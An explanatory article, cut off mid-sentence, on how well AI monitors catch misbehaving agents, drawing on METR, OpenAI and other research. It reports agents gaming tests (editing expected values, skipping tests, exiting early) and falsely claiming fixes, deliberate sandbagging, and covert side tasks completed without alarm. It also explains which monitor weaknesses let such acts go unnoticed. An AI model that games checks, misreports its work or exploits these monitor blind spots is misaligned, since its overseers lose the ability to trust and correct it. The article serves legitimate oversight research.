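# How AI monitors fare against more capable agents, and when an agent's reasoning misleads them

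## What a monitor reads and how its accuracy is measured

In AI monitoring, one language model checks the conduct of another. The model being checked, called the agent, opens files, runs programs and edits code over many steps without a person approving each one. The other model, called the monitor, receives a record of what the agent did and judges whether it misbehaved. Developers use monitors because agents produce more work than people can read. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade publication, OpenAI ran one monitoring system over tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months.

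Many agents today are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before they act or answer. This writing is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains that reading the trace might help a monitor because this training generally rewards only the final answer. The trace may therefore contain things that training would discourage in an answer, such as an intention to cheat. The paper adds that traces are incomplete accounts of how a model reached its result.

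### One edit, seen three ways

Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a function that adds up invoices. An automated test expects a total of 10.05, but the function returns 10.04. The agent works on the rounding without finding the fault, then changes the expected total in the test file to 10.04. The test now passes although the bug is still there, and the agent reports that it has fixed the problem.

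Real agents have tampered with tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) cites a developer's complaint that a coding assistant deleted his test file when the tests failed. In the paper's experiments, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed the condition in a test despite an instruction in capital letters not to modify the tests, and added a comment that justified the change by the way Python handles classes.

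A monitor's scope, the part of the record it receives, determines what it could learn about the invoice edit. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compares three scopes. A monitor limited to actions and answers would see that the agent changed the test, left the function as it was and claimed success. That is strong evidence of cheating, but programmers sometimes correct a faulty test, and the monitor would have to work out the right total itself to determine whether this test was faulty.

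A monitor that sees only the reasoning trace might find a sentence such as "I can't locate the rounding error, but the test will pass if I change the expected value." This shows the agent's motive but not whether it changed the value. An agent can consider a shortcut and drop it, so a monitor that flags every passing thought of cheating will flag runs in which the agent didn't cheat. With the full transcript, the monitor can compare the plan with the edit and the edit with the final claim.

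In almost every setting that OpenAI studied, monitoring the trace was substantially more effective than monitoring actions and answers alone. The benefit varies with the type of misbehaviour. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, tested monitors on labelled agent transcripts in *MALT* (2025). Access to the trace made little difference to detecting reward hacking (exploiting a task or its scoring in an unintended way, as the invoice agent did), but it was key to detecting sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). METR suspects this is because a cheat is usually visible in the code, while a deliberate mistake can look the same as an honest one.

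### From a suspicion score to an alarm

Many monitors output a suspicion score, which is converted to a yes or no using a threshold. In the experiments behind METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), the monitor gave each run a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted a run as flagged if its score reached the threshold. Two rates describe a monitor's accuracy. The catch rate, or true positive rate, is the share of misbehaving runs that it flags. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of innocent runs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, and a monitor that flagged every run would have a catch rate of 100%, so a catch rate means little without the false alarm rate.

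Researchers use innocent runs to choose the threshold. METR gave its agents a stated task and, in some runs, a side task that the monitor wasn't told about, such as copying a line of text into a particular file. METR treated the runs without a side task as innocent and set the threshold so that the monitor flagged 5% of them. With 200 innocent runs, for instance, the threshold would be just below the tenth-highest score. The researchers then apply that threshold to the runs with a side task and count how many the monitor flags.

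The resulting threshold can be surprisingly low. For one pairing, with GPT-5 as the monitor, it was 0.12. A run with a score of 0.2 would therefore have raised an alarm, even though that score, read as a probability, means the run was four times as likely to be innocent as not. Some monitors give high scores more readily than others, so researchers fix the false alarm rate rather than the score to make catch rates comparable. The 5% rate holds only for runs that resemble the ones the researchers used to set the threshold, and it may change if the agent's ordinary work changes.

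Researchers also report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which does not depend on any single threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen misbehaving run gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen innocent one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On the transcripts in MALT, METR's best monitors reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. At a 5% false alarm rate, the best of them caught between 80% and 90% of the misbehaving runs.

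### Why most alarms can be false

When misbehaviour is rare, even a monitor with a low false alarm rate can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of misbehaviour and wrongly flags 5% of innocent runs. If 1% of 10,000 runs involve misbehaviour, the monitor flags 80 of those 100 runs and misses 20. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 innocent runs, so only about one in seven of its 575 alarms is genuine.

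So many alarms are false because misbehaviour is rare, and a better catch rate barely helps. Even if the monitor caught all 100 misbehaving runs, 495 of its 595 alarms would still be false. For half the alarms to be genuine at the original catch rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.8%. This example assumes that 1% of runs misbehave to keep the arithmetic easy, and the true share for any deployed agent is hard to know. METR warns against estimating it from the share of misbehaving runs in MALT, because METR's staff searched for suspicious transcripts.

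How much 495 false alarms matter depends on what happens after each alarm. Korbak and colleagues point out that a high false alarm rate is tolerable where the developer can easily have the agent retry the step. It is harder to tolerate when people must review each alarm. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts in OpenAI's internal system, many of them from deliberate tests by staff, and went to safety and security teams for review. At a 5% false alarm rate, ten million innocent sessions would have given those teams half a million false alarms to review.

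### One number for two rates

To compare many agents and monitors, researchers often want a single score. Plain accuracy will not do, since a monitor that never flags anything would be right about 99% of the runs in the example above. OpenAI's researchers use a measure called g-mean², which Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, define as the catch rate multiplied by the true negative rate, the share of innocent runs that the monitor leaves alone:

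g-mean² = catch rate × (1 − false alarm rate)

The monitor in the example scores 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. Monitors that always or never raise an alarm score 0. A monitor that flips a coin flags half the misbehaving runs and correctly passes half the others, so it scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. This is the best score that guessing can achieve, because a monitor that flags runs at random with probability p scores p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. A monitor that scores 0.25 may therefore be doing no better than chance.

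The F1 score, another common summary measure, is misleading when agents misbehave at different rates. It is the harmonic mean of the catch rate and the precision. Precision is the share of alarms that are genuine, so it depends on how common misbehaviour is. If a monitor has an 80% catch rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, its F1 is about 0.24 for an agent that misbehaves in 1% of its runs and about 0.86 for one that misbehaves in half of them. The second agent therefore looks much easier to monitor, but the monitor is equally good at telling bad runs from good ones for both agents, and its g-mean² is 0.76 in each case. Misbehaviour rates do vary this widely. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks in one of their test sets and 2.9% of those in another.

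G-mean² does not show how much work a monitor's false alarms create. A monitor with a 77% catch rate and a 1% false alarm rate also scores about 0.76, yet it would raise 99 false alarms on the 10,000 runs, while the other monitor would raise 495. This hardly matters when comparing how readable two agents are, but a developer deciding whether to deploy a monitor needs both rates.

### Who knows which runs misbehaved

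Calculating any of these figures requires knowing whether the agent misbehaved in each run. Zhong and colleagues rewrote the tests of existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating. It is harder to confirm that a run is innocent. When the team ran its monitors on the unaltered benchmarks, most of the flagged transcripts that it checked by hand showed real cheating, so the share of transcripts flagged there is only an upper limit on the false alarm rate.

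MALT has a similar problem, because it includes 8,229 runs that METR presumes are free of misbehaviour but that nobody reviewed in full. An estimated 6% of these labels are wrong. A flawless monitor would flag the mislabelled runs, and these would count as false alarms, giving it a false alarm rate of 6% on this group, above the 5% that METR allows. METR reports its monitoring results only on the transcripts that people reviewed.

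Some experiments create the behaviour by changing one thing in the agent's surroundings, such as by adding a hint, and then compare many runs with and without the change. Small samples can make the results misleading. In one of OpenAI's training runs, monitorability on a sandbagging test seemed to fall late in the run. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, traced the fall to noise. The model was no longer sandbagging on many of the problems, and the calculation penalised the monitor for not finding intent behind ordinary mistakes. They now use 60% of the samples to decide whether the change had a real effect on a problem and compute the score from the other 40%.

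### Two sides of monitorability

OpenAI defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. The property may be misbehaviour or something harmless, such as whether the agent relied on a hint. Monitorability requires both that the agent's output contain the relevant information and that the particular monitor be able to extract it.

A reasoning trace can be faithful, meaning that it truly reports the process behind the answer, and still be useless to a monitor that can't understand it. For example, an agent might write out every step accurately in French for a monitor that knows no French. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) score traces separately for coverage, whether all the necessary reasoning is there, and legibility, whether the user can follow it. Under their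 rules, a trace in a foreign language can earn full marks for coverage and none for legibility. They found that the model DeepSeek-R1 did occasionally switch to Chinese, whatever language the user had written in.

A trace can also be easy to monitor without being completely faithful. Guan and colleagues describe an agent that does a long multiplication and skips the step 2 × 2 = 4 because it has memorized the result. A monitor that has also memorized the result can still follow the trace easily. The researchers therefore care about faithfulness only so far as it affects what a monitor can detect.

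Xiong and colleagues instead treat monitorability as an intrinsic property of the agent, regardless of the monitor's abilities. This may be a fair simplification in their experiments, because their main monitor, with 32 billion parameters, was at least eight times the size of the agents it read. But results from Zhong and colleagues show that the monitor's ability also matters. On the harder of their two benchmarks, which involves changes across several files, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42–50% of the cheating runs, while the more capable Claude Opus 4 caught 57–65% with the same prompt and the same agents.

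In practice, the monitor is often a smaller model than the agent. One reason is cost, since the monitor has to read what the agent wrote on every run, nearly all of them innocent, and a larger model costs more per page. Another is speed. A fast monitor could check an action before the agent carries it out, whereas a slow one either holds up the work or reports afterwards, which is good enough for an edited test file but too late for a payment. Developers may also trust an older, weaker model more than the new one they want to check, and OpenAI describes overseeing strong agents with trusted but weaker monitors as a goal in its own right. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that evidence on how the relative strength of agent and monitor affects detection can inform how cheaply developers can build their safeguards.

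That leaves open whether small monitors would keep catching agents at the same rate as the agents improve, or whether the catch rate would collapse. A developer would want to know this before relying on such a monitor. The agent's reasoning trace may also mislead the monitor. In the invoice example, the trace exposed the agent. But if the agent had persuaded itself, through motivated reasoning, that the expected total was a typing error, the trace would have contained a sensible-looking case for changing it. A monitor that flagged the edit on sight might not flag it after reading that case.

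## How detection changes as the agent outgrows the monitor

Experiments that METR published in January 2026 provide the most direct evidence on whether a weaker monitor can keep up with a stronger agent. METR used language models of widely different ability as agents, then had monitors ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 read the transcripts. It could therefore examine the effect of the agent's ability separately from that of the monitor's.

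### A main task and a side task

The agent was supposed to complete both its main task and the side task without alerting the monitor. METR treats this as a stand-in for sabotage or sandbagging, which an agent would also have to carry out alongside its assigned work.

The six main tasks came from HCAST, METR's collection of multistep software tasks. In the shortest, the agent looked up the number of votes in an Austrian election, which took a person just under two minutes. The longest was a machine-learning exercise, listed at 480 minutes in METR's table of tasks, although the text gives four hours as the top of the range. Another task was to identify a molecule. The other three were versions of one puzzle, in which the agent tried to get a secret out of a small language model, so the six tasks covered only four kinds of problem.

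The nine side tasks ranged from about ten seconds to two hours of human work. One was counting the odd numbers in a short list, and the hardest was a mathematical puzzle. Some had harmless and harmful versions, such as installing an ordinary tool or a package with a severe security flaw.

The monitor read the main task and the transcript, then estimated the probability that the agent was pursuing some other task. METR told it not to flag behaviour that the main task would normally require, even hacking, because an agent trying to extract a secret will do some odd things for legitimate reasons. METR set the threshold separately for each pairing of agent and monitor, always to give a 5% false alarm rate.

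### Competence and discretion

METR reports its main results as "percent uncaught", the share of runs in which the agent completes the side task and the monitor does not flag the run. This is the product of two quantities:

percent uncaught = share of runs in which the side task succeeds × share of those runs that the monitor misses

Percent uncaught depends on how often the agent completes the side task as well as how often the monitor misses it. Suppose one agent completes the side task in 40% of its runs and the monitor misses half of those. Its percent uncaught is 20%. If a more competent agent completes the side task in 90% of its runs and the monitor again misses half, its percent uncaught is 45%, even though the monitor is equally good at catching both agents. An agent that never completed the side task would score 0 even if the monitor never raised an alarm.

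Percent uncaught is a reasonable measure of danger, since failed sabotage usually does less harm than successful sabotage. But it combines how well the agent performs the side task with how well it avoids being caught, and only the latter bears on whether monitors get worse at catching stronger agents. METR therefore also reports results for successful side tasks alone, where the share of uncaught runs is 100% minus the catch rate. This also reduces the effect of refusals. OpenAI's o3-pro, for instance, almost always refused the side tasks that involved a harmful package or a hacking tool. The restriction makes little difference for GPT-5, which failed the side task in only 9% of its runs.

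Leaving out the failures can distort the comparison in a different way. A weak agent succeeds mainly at easy side tasks, and some of these take only one small action, which gives a monitor little to notice. The agent could look more discreet than it is because its failures at longer, more conspicuous tasks are left out. Percent uncaught has the opposite bias, since it counts a weak agent's failures as if they were the monitor's successes.

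### Measuring the capability gap

To put agents and monitors on one scale, METR used the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve to the results. For a task that takes a person *t* minutes, the curve has the form

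P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *h* is the model's horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half. If β is 1, a model with a horizon of 60 minutes succeeds at 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The horizon is a measure of difficulty, and the model itself usually finishes much faster than a person.

The capability gap is then the agent's horizon divided by the monitor's. A ratio suits this curve better than a difference in minutes because the formula puts a model's odds of success at (*h*/*t*)^β. If two models have the same β and one has four times the other's horizon, its odds are higher by the same factor on short and long tasks. An extra hour would be a large gain for a model with a ten-minute horizon but a small one for a model with a twenty-hour horizon.

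These ratios are sensitive to how METR measures the horizons. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in late January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The ratio rose from about 16 to about 59, although neither model had changed. The monitoring study came out ten days before the revision, so its ratios presumably use the older estimates.

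### Stronger monitors catch more, and stronger agents get past more often

METR found clear trends: monitors with longer horizons were better at detecting that a given agent was pursuing a side task, and agents with longer horizons more often completed the side task without an alarm. When the monitors could not see the reasoning trace, the percentage uncaught rose with the ratio of the agent's horizon to the monitor's. This is a correlation across pairs of models, and METR does not present it as a formula for calculating a catch rate from the ratio.

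METR reports these trends as percent uncaught, so part of the stronger agents' advantage may be that they finish more side tasks. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could also plan privately, because they write a separate reasoning trace that METR could hide from the monitor. Older models such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o have no separate trace, so the monitor saw everything they wrote, and they often mentioned the side task openly. METR acknowledges that this handicaps them and suggests giving them a hidden scratchpad in future experiments. Until someone does this, it is hard to tell how much of the difference between old and new agents comes from ability and how much from the hidden trace.

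The pattern is less clear when the monitor can read the trace. METR had fewer of these runs because its access to visible traces was incompatible with its rules for keeping unpublished tasks private. Including the trace also made the transcripts longer, which caused problems for some weaker monitors.

METR also looked for a relationship between task length and how easily monitors caught the agent, but found nothing convincing. Six main tasks and nine side tasks are probably too few to show one.

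### How much the reasoning trace helped

Showing the monitors GPT-5's reasoning trace raised their average catch rate from 52% to 80%, which cut their misses by more than half. Showing them Claude Sonnet 4.5's trace raised the rate from 72% to 78%, which cut their misses by about a fifth. Both results cover only successful side tasks.

METR has corrected these figures twice. The post originally gave GPT-5's catch rates as 39% without the trace and 92% with it. A correction on 27 January 2026 changed them to 30% and 88%, and another on 23 July changed them to the current 52% and 80%. The estimated benefit of the trace for GPT-5 therefore went from 53 points to 58 and then to 28. The post's opening summary still gives it as more than 50 points. The July correction also lowered both of Claude Sonnet 4.5's rates, from 80% and 85%, but barely changed the difference between them.

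Claude Sonnet 4.5's gain may have been smaller because METR had only summaries of its traces, whereas it had GPT-5's in full. A summary can leave out the one sentence that mentions the side task. METR also suggests that monitors may have had less room to improve because they already caught Claude Sonnet 4.5 so often. The correction weakens that explanation, because monitors without the trace missed 28% of the successful runs, which left room for a much larger improvement than six points.

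The rates for the two agents are not directly comparable because METR included only runs in which the agent succeeded and the monitor could process the transcript, so each agent contributed a different mix of tasks. Still, the agents' time horizons were close in METR's older estimates, at 138 minutes for GPT-5 and 122 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the catch rates without the reasoning trace were 20 points apart. Some of that gap may come from the mix of tasks, and some from differences in the models' behavior that a time horizon does not measure.

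The choice of monitors matters too. METR averaged the monitors' catch rates, giving weak monitors as much weight as strong ones, so a developer with a good monitor could expect to do better than the average. At OpenAI's request, METR used only OpenAI models to read the GPT-5 transcripts from the service that provided visible traces, so the 80% figure measures how well OpenAI's monitors did with OpenAI's own agent.

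### Failing to notice and excusing

A monitor can miss a side task either because it doesn't notice the relevant act or because it notices the act and excuses it. METR found both errors in the monitors' written reviews.

The weakest monitors often failed to notice when an agent did something unrelated to its main task. In one run, the agent downloaded and ran an unrelated security tool, but GPT-4 Turbo gave the run a suspicion score of 0 and wrote that the agent had worked only on what it was asked to do. Somewhat stronger monitors made this mistake mainly on long transcripts. GPT-4o, for example, gave a score of 0 to a run in which the agent interrupted a machine-learning exercise to solve an unrelated combinatorics problem.

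Most monitors, however, described the agent's actions well, including those unrelated to the main task. Their errors came in judging those actions. In another run, GPT-4o reported that the agent had used a security tool, but reasoned that this might be one way of exploring the main task and did not flag the run. Its review contained everything a person would have needed to raise an alarm. METR describes this kind of failure as relatively common.

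METR found that even some of the best monitors were too lenient about odd extra actions that a person would probably question. In one case, an agent kept returning to an irrelevant phrase in its notes. GPT-5 scored the run 0.03, well below the threshold of 0.12, and described the note-taking as harmless record-keeping. Its review did not mention that the agent had checked the phrase repeatedly.

The two errors need different remedies. A monitor that loses track of a long transcript may do better if it reads the transcript in shorter pieces. That is unlikely to help a monitor that finds the suspicious act but explains it as innocent, which instead needs a better understanding of what the main task requires. Lowering the threshold can catch a run that the monitor excused but still scored as slightly suspicious, but not a run that it scored at 0, unless the developer is willing to flag everything.

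Some misses had more to do with the side task than with the monitor's ability. GPT-5 caught nearly every successful run when the side task was long or involved an obviously unrelated tool. It mostly missed runs in which the agent could work out a short answer in its hidden reasoning and then write only a number or a few words. METR doubts that even a very capable monitor could reliably identify such runs from the visible actions. Including more of these side tasks would lower every monitor's catch rate, so GPT-5's 52% without the trace partly reflects which nine side tasks METR chose.

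### How firm the results are

The thresholds are a large source of noise. With 120 innocent runs, a 5% false alarm rate means about six runs determine the threshold. If a few of those are unusual, the threshold moves, and so does the catch rate.

METR estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling its existing runs and recalculating the results. When it kept the threshold fixed, the 95% confidence intervals were at most about 10 percentage points wide. When it also recalculated the threshold for each sample, some intervals widened to about 50 points. A measured uncaught rate of 40% could then be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 65%. The intervals also don't directly account for the choice of side tasks. The broad trends are more trustworthy than the result for any one pair of agent and monitor, because they draw on many pairs, but the study can't give a developer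 a dependable catch rate for a particular pair.

METR's treatment of long transcripts also makes some weak monitors look worse than they should. When a transcript exceeded the amount of text a monitor could read at once, METR recorded a suspicion score of 0, so a misbehaving run counted as missed. This affected 23% of runs for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.7% for DeepSeek-R1 and less than 4% for each of the other monitors. Most of these cases involved visible reasoning traces, which make transcripts longer. Some of the weak monitors' misses when they were shown the reasoning therefore reflect transcript length rather than misjudgment.

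When METR kept only the runs that every monitor could process, all the monitors did better with visible traces than without them. Those runs were shorter, though, and METR suspects they were easier to monitor. A better test would divide long transcripts into pieces, which METR said it was working on.

Catch rates could be much lower for an agent with practice at this kind of task. METR did not train its agents to do side tasks unnoticed, and most of them behaved very suspiciously. Few runs involved anything sophisticated. But METR also did little to improve its monitors' performance, so the study doesn't show which side would gain more from extra effort.

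As of late November 2026, neither METR's *Notes* nor its *Updates* listed a larger edition of the study that might resolve these questions. METR has continued other work on monitoring. In its progress report for December 2025 to February 2026, it said it had improved the monitors it uses to catch cheating and deliberate underperformance in its own evaluations. In August, it announced funding for projects that include evaluating monitoring systems. In September, it published a note on a monitor that checks an agent's actions one at a time and can block them.

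### What happens if the monitor is never replaced

If the ratio of horizons does affect detection, the schedule on which a developer replaces its monitor becomes important. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, puts the doubling time of the best models' horizons at four months. Suppose the agent is always the best model available and the monitor matches the best model of *L* months earlier. The ratio between them is then

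ratio = 2^(*L*/4)

A monitor that stays eight months behind the agent is two doublings behind, so the ratio of the agent's horizon to the monitor's is 4. The ratio stays at 4 as long as the developer keeps upgrading both models and the trend holds, even though both horizons grow eightfold each year. The ratio is the same if the monitor is a new but small model whose horizon equals that of the best model eight months ago.

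If the developer never replaces the monitor, *L* keeps growing over time. If the monitor starts level with the agent, the ratio reaches 8 after one year and 64 after two. Many developers would presumably do something in between. If a developer upgraded its agent continuously but replaced the monitor once a year, each time with a model eight months behind the best, the ratio would start at 4 and climb to 32 just before the next replacement.

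These numbers depend heavily on the doubling time. METR estimated it at 196 days for 2019 to 2025, 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024. The table shows the ratio for each estimate.

| Doubling time | Monitor always eight months behind | Monitor level at first, then not replaced for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 131 days | 3.6 | 6.9 |
| Four months | 4 | 8 |
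| 89 days | 6.7 | 17 |

A monitor left in place for a year falls almost five times as far behind the agent under the shortest estimated doubling time as under the longest. Errors in the doubling time matter less for a monitor that stays a fixed time behind the agent, and the ratio of the agent's capability to the monitor's does not keep growing. A constant ratio keeps the catch rate constant only if detection depends on the gap between them rather than on the monitor's own competence.

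A constant ratio between time horizons may not mean a constant gap in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks taking a person 30 minutes were barely harder for AI systems than tasks taking two minutes, while outside that range difficulty rose almost linearly with the logarithm. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

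This makes it harder to use METR's monitoring results to predict what will happen with newer models. The version of GPT-4 with a 3.6-minute horizon lies near the bottom of Fithian's flat stretch. The difference in ability between it and an agent with ten times its horizon may be fairly small, whereas the same ratio between two 2026 models would mean a larger difference. If detection depends on the difference in ability, results from the older pairs could make a given ratio look safer than it would be today.

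### Agents beyond the range of the measure

For the strongest agents of 2026, the ratio is hard to calculate. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Estimating a model's horizon requires both tasks it can do and tasks it can't, and METR has too few tasks that the best models can't do. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. With GPT-5 as the monitor, whose estimated horizon is 214 minutes, the ratio could be anywhere from 1.4 to 18.5, before allowing for the uncertainty in GPT-5's own horizon.

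Cheating also makes an agent's time horizon harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the tests so often that its measured horizon depended on how METR scored those attempts. The horizon was 11.3 hours if they counted as failures, 71 hours (with an interval from 13 to 11,400) if they were discarded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. With the same GPT-5 monitor, the agent's horizon would be about 3, about 20 or more than 75 times the monitor's.

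A developer in this position could instead estimate the ratio from the time between evaluations. METR published its evaluations of GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol less than eleven months apart. With a steady four-month doubling time, the ratio would be about 6, which is within the range of the direct estimates. But this only replaces an uncertain measurement with the assumption that both models lie on the trend.

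The longest tasks also have uncertain lengths. METR's revised set has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and used estimates for the rest. According to a later analysis by METR (2026), errors in task lengths probably inflate the 50% horizons of the most capable models. Correcting for these errors might reduce those horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%. If the agent's horizon shrank by 30% and the monitor's did not change, a ratio of 4 between them would fall to 2.8.

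Even a precise ratio would apply only to the kind of work METR tested, mostly software and research tasks. One of the main researchers behind the time-horizon work warns in a note for METR (2026) that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude. For example, they are 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision. A monitor that is close to its agent in programming might be far behind it when both have to interpret a screen.

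*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's new capability evaluations in November. Newsroom America reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including one in which models design new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of those designs useful, although the models kept improving quickly on work that a computer can check. An agent may therefore be well ahead of its monitor at coding but hardly ahead at work that requires judgement, so a single ratio could not describe both gaps.

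## Whether the gap or the monitor's own competence decides the outcome

A developer who wants to keep using a small monitor needs to know what its detection depends on. It may depend on the monitor's ability relative to the agent's, in which case every improvement in the agent makes the monitor less useful. It may instead depend on whether the monitor is capable enough to make the judgement, regardless of the agent's ability, so a monitor that is good enough today could still be good enough for a much stronger agent.

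If A is the agent's ability, M is the monitor's ability and R is the ability that the judgement requires, the two hypotheses are:

relative hypothesis: the catch rate depends on M / A

absolute hypothesis: the catch rate depends on M / R

Suppose both models' time horizons grow eightfold in a year, the agent's from 4 hours to 32 and the monitor's from 1 hour to 8. The relative hypothesis predicts no change in the catch rate, because the agent's horizon is still four times the monitor's. The absolute hypothesis predicts that the catch rate rises until the monitor reaches the horizon the judgement requires, then levels off. If that horizon is 2 hours, the monitor becomes adequate during the year. If it is 30 minutes, the monitor was adequate from the start, so the absolute hypothesis also predicts almost no change.

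A steady catch rate therefore can't tell a developer which hypothesis is right. It is more informative to change one model at a time.

| Change | Relative hypothesis | Absolute hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent improves | Catch rate falls | No change |
| Only the monitor improves | Catch rate rises | Catch rate rises, then levels off |
| Both improve at the same rate | No change | Catch rate rises, then levels off |

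METR found that misses rose with the ratio of the agent's time horizon to the monitor's. This doesn't establish whether the gap or the monitor's own competence decides the outcome, because the monitor's horizon is part of the ratio and could produce such a trend by itself.

The table holds R fixed, but developers give stronger agents harder work. Judging whether a change to an invoice test is a repair or a cheat takes some arithmetic, but judging a change to a compiler takes specialist knowledge. If R rises in step with A, the two hypotheses make the same predictions. The absolute hypothesis is good news for developers only if some sign of misbehaviour stays easy to recognise as the work gets harder.

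### A weaker monitor and a stronger agent

An early experiment at OpenAI suggested that the reasoning trace can provide such a sign. In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that they had used GPT-4o to monitor a reasoning model during its training. The abstract mentions o3-mini as an example of such a model, but the agent was an unnamed successor that did better on hard reasoning tasks. GPT-4o was a much weaker programmer than either.

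The agent had to add features to a program so that all its tests passed. During training it discovered two shortcuts that worked almost everywhere: ending the program before all the tests had run, and raising an error that made the testing software skip the tests. Once the researchers knew about these cheats, they could find them with a simple text search and use the results to check the monitors.

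| Monitor and scope | Early exit caught | Skipped tests caught | Both cheats together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, actions and outputs only | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| GPT-4o, full transcript | 93% | 97% | 95% |
| GPT-4o-mini, full transcript | 17% | 6% | 12% |

The paper gives no false alarm rate, so these catch rates are not comparable with METR's, which allow 5% false alarms. It does give an approximate precision for GPT-4o, 81% from actions and outputs and 77% from the full transcript. For every 100 runs with one of the two cheats, the monitor would have flagged roughly 14 other runs from actions and outputs and 28 from the full transcript. Some of these alarms were probably correct, because the monitor was looking for any kind of cheating and the text search could find only two kinds. The trace let GPT-4o catch far more cheats, but the extra alarms make the size of the improvement less certain.

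Recognising a cheat from the full transcript can take much less skill than inventing it. In one run, the agent got past an error by writing an imitation of the data library pandas, and it deleted or replaced 19 other files until the tests passed. This required understanding how the program, the library and the tests fitted together. A monitor that saw only the edits would need much of the same understanding to tell that they were not a real solution. In another run, the agent wrote "Let's hack" in its trace after failing to find a proper solution. A monitor can understand that remark without being able to program as well as the agent.

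Baker and colleagues also explain why an agent might write such things. What a reasoning model writes in its trace affects what it writes next, so after writing about skipping the tests, it is more likely to write code that skips them than a proper fix. Training reinforces traces that lead to high scores, and these are likely to be in ordinary language because the model first learned to write from human text. A written plan that helps the agent carry out a complicated cheat can therefore also help a monitor recognise the cheat.

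In terms of the absolute hypothesis, the trace lowers R, but only when the agent needs to plan in writing. The researchers found trace monitoring less effective against simpler tricks, such as special formatting or trigger phrases that fool the model scoring the answers.

GPT-4o-mini's results show that a monitor still needs some competence to read a stated intention. Both hypotheses predict that it would catch less than GPT-4o, the stronger monitor. But Baker and colleagues report that it often returned no verdict despite clear instructions, and they suspect that long prompts and poor instruction-following caused much of the shortfall. It would presumably have the same trouble with a weaker agent's transcripts if they were equally long. This favours the absolute hypothesis, though the researchers call the result preliminary.

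GPT-4o's few misses were different. In the two examples in the paper, it identified the cheat but excused it. One agent had ended the program early but had also written some working code, and GPT-4o accepted the whole solution. Another had skipped tests, which GPT-4o treated as covering only optional features. The researchers had used the first prompt they tried, and expected a stricter prompt or a majority vote over several verdicts to help.

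A second experiment in the paper used GPT-4o as the monitor throughout while the agent changed. A less advanced agent trained on coding tasks where it could edit the tests, although its instructions forbade this. The researchers counted a run as cheating if the tests passed but at least one failed after they undid the agent's edits. GPT-4o read only the trace, and the agent was not penalized for what it wrote there. As training went on, the agent passed the tests more often, largely by cheating, and GPT-4o's catch rate rose to almost 100% by the halfway point.

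Under the relative hypothesis, the rate should have fallen. It rose because the agent stated its intention to cheat more openly, a factor that isn't part of either hypothesis. This result is only a weak test of the two hypotheses, since the agent was mostly learning one easy cheat rather than becoming more capable in general.

### Predicting the output and judging it

GPT-4o's misses suggest that a monitor can understand what an agent is doing and still judge it wrongly. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) separates these two abilities mathematically. In its analysis, the monitor reads the prompt and the reasoning trace but not the output, and has to predict whether the output has some property, such as tampering with a test.

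An ideal monitor would first work out how likely the agent is to produce each possible output after writing that trace. It would then judge how likely each output is to count as tampering, and average those probabilities, weighting each by how likely the agent is to produce that output.

Suppose the invoice agent writes that the test would pass if it changed the expected total. After writing this, it makes the change in 90% of runs and drops the idea in the other 10%, and every such change is a cheat. The ideal monitor would give a suspicion score of 0.9. A real monitor can fall short in two ways:

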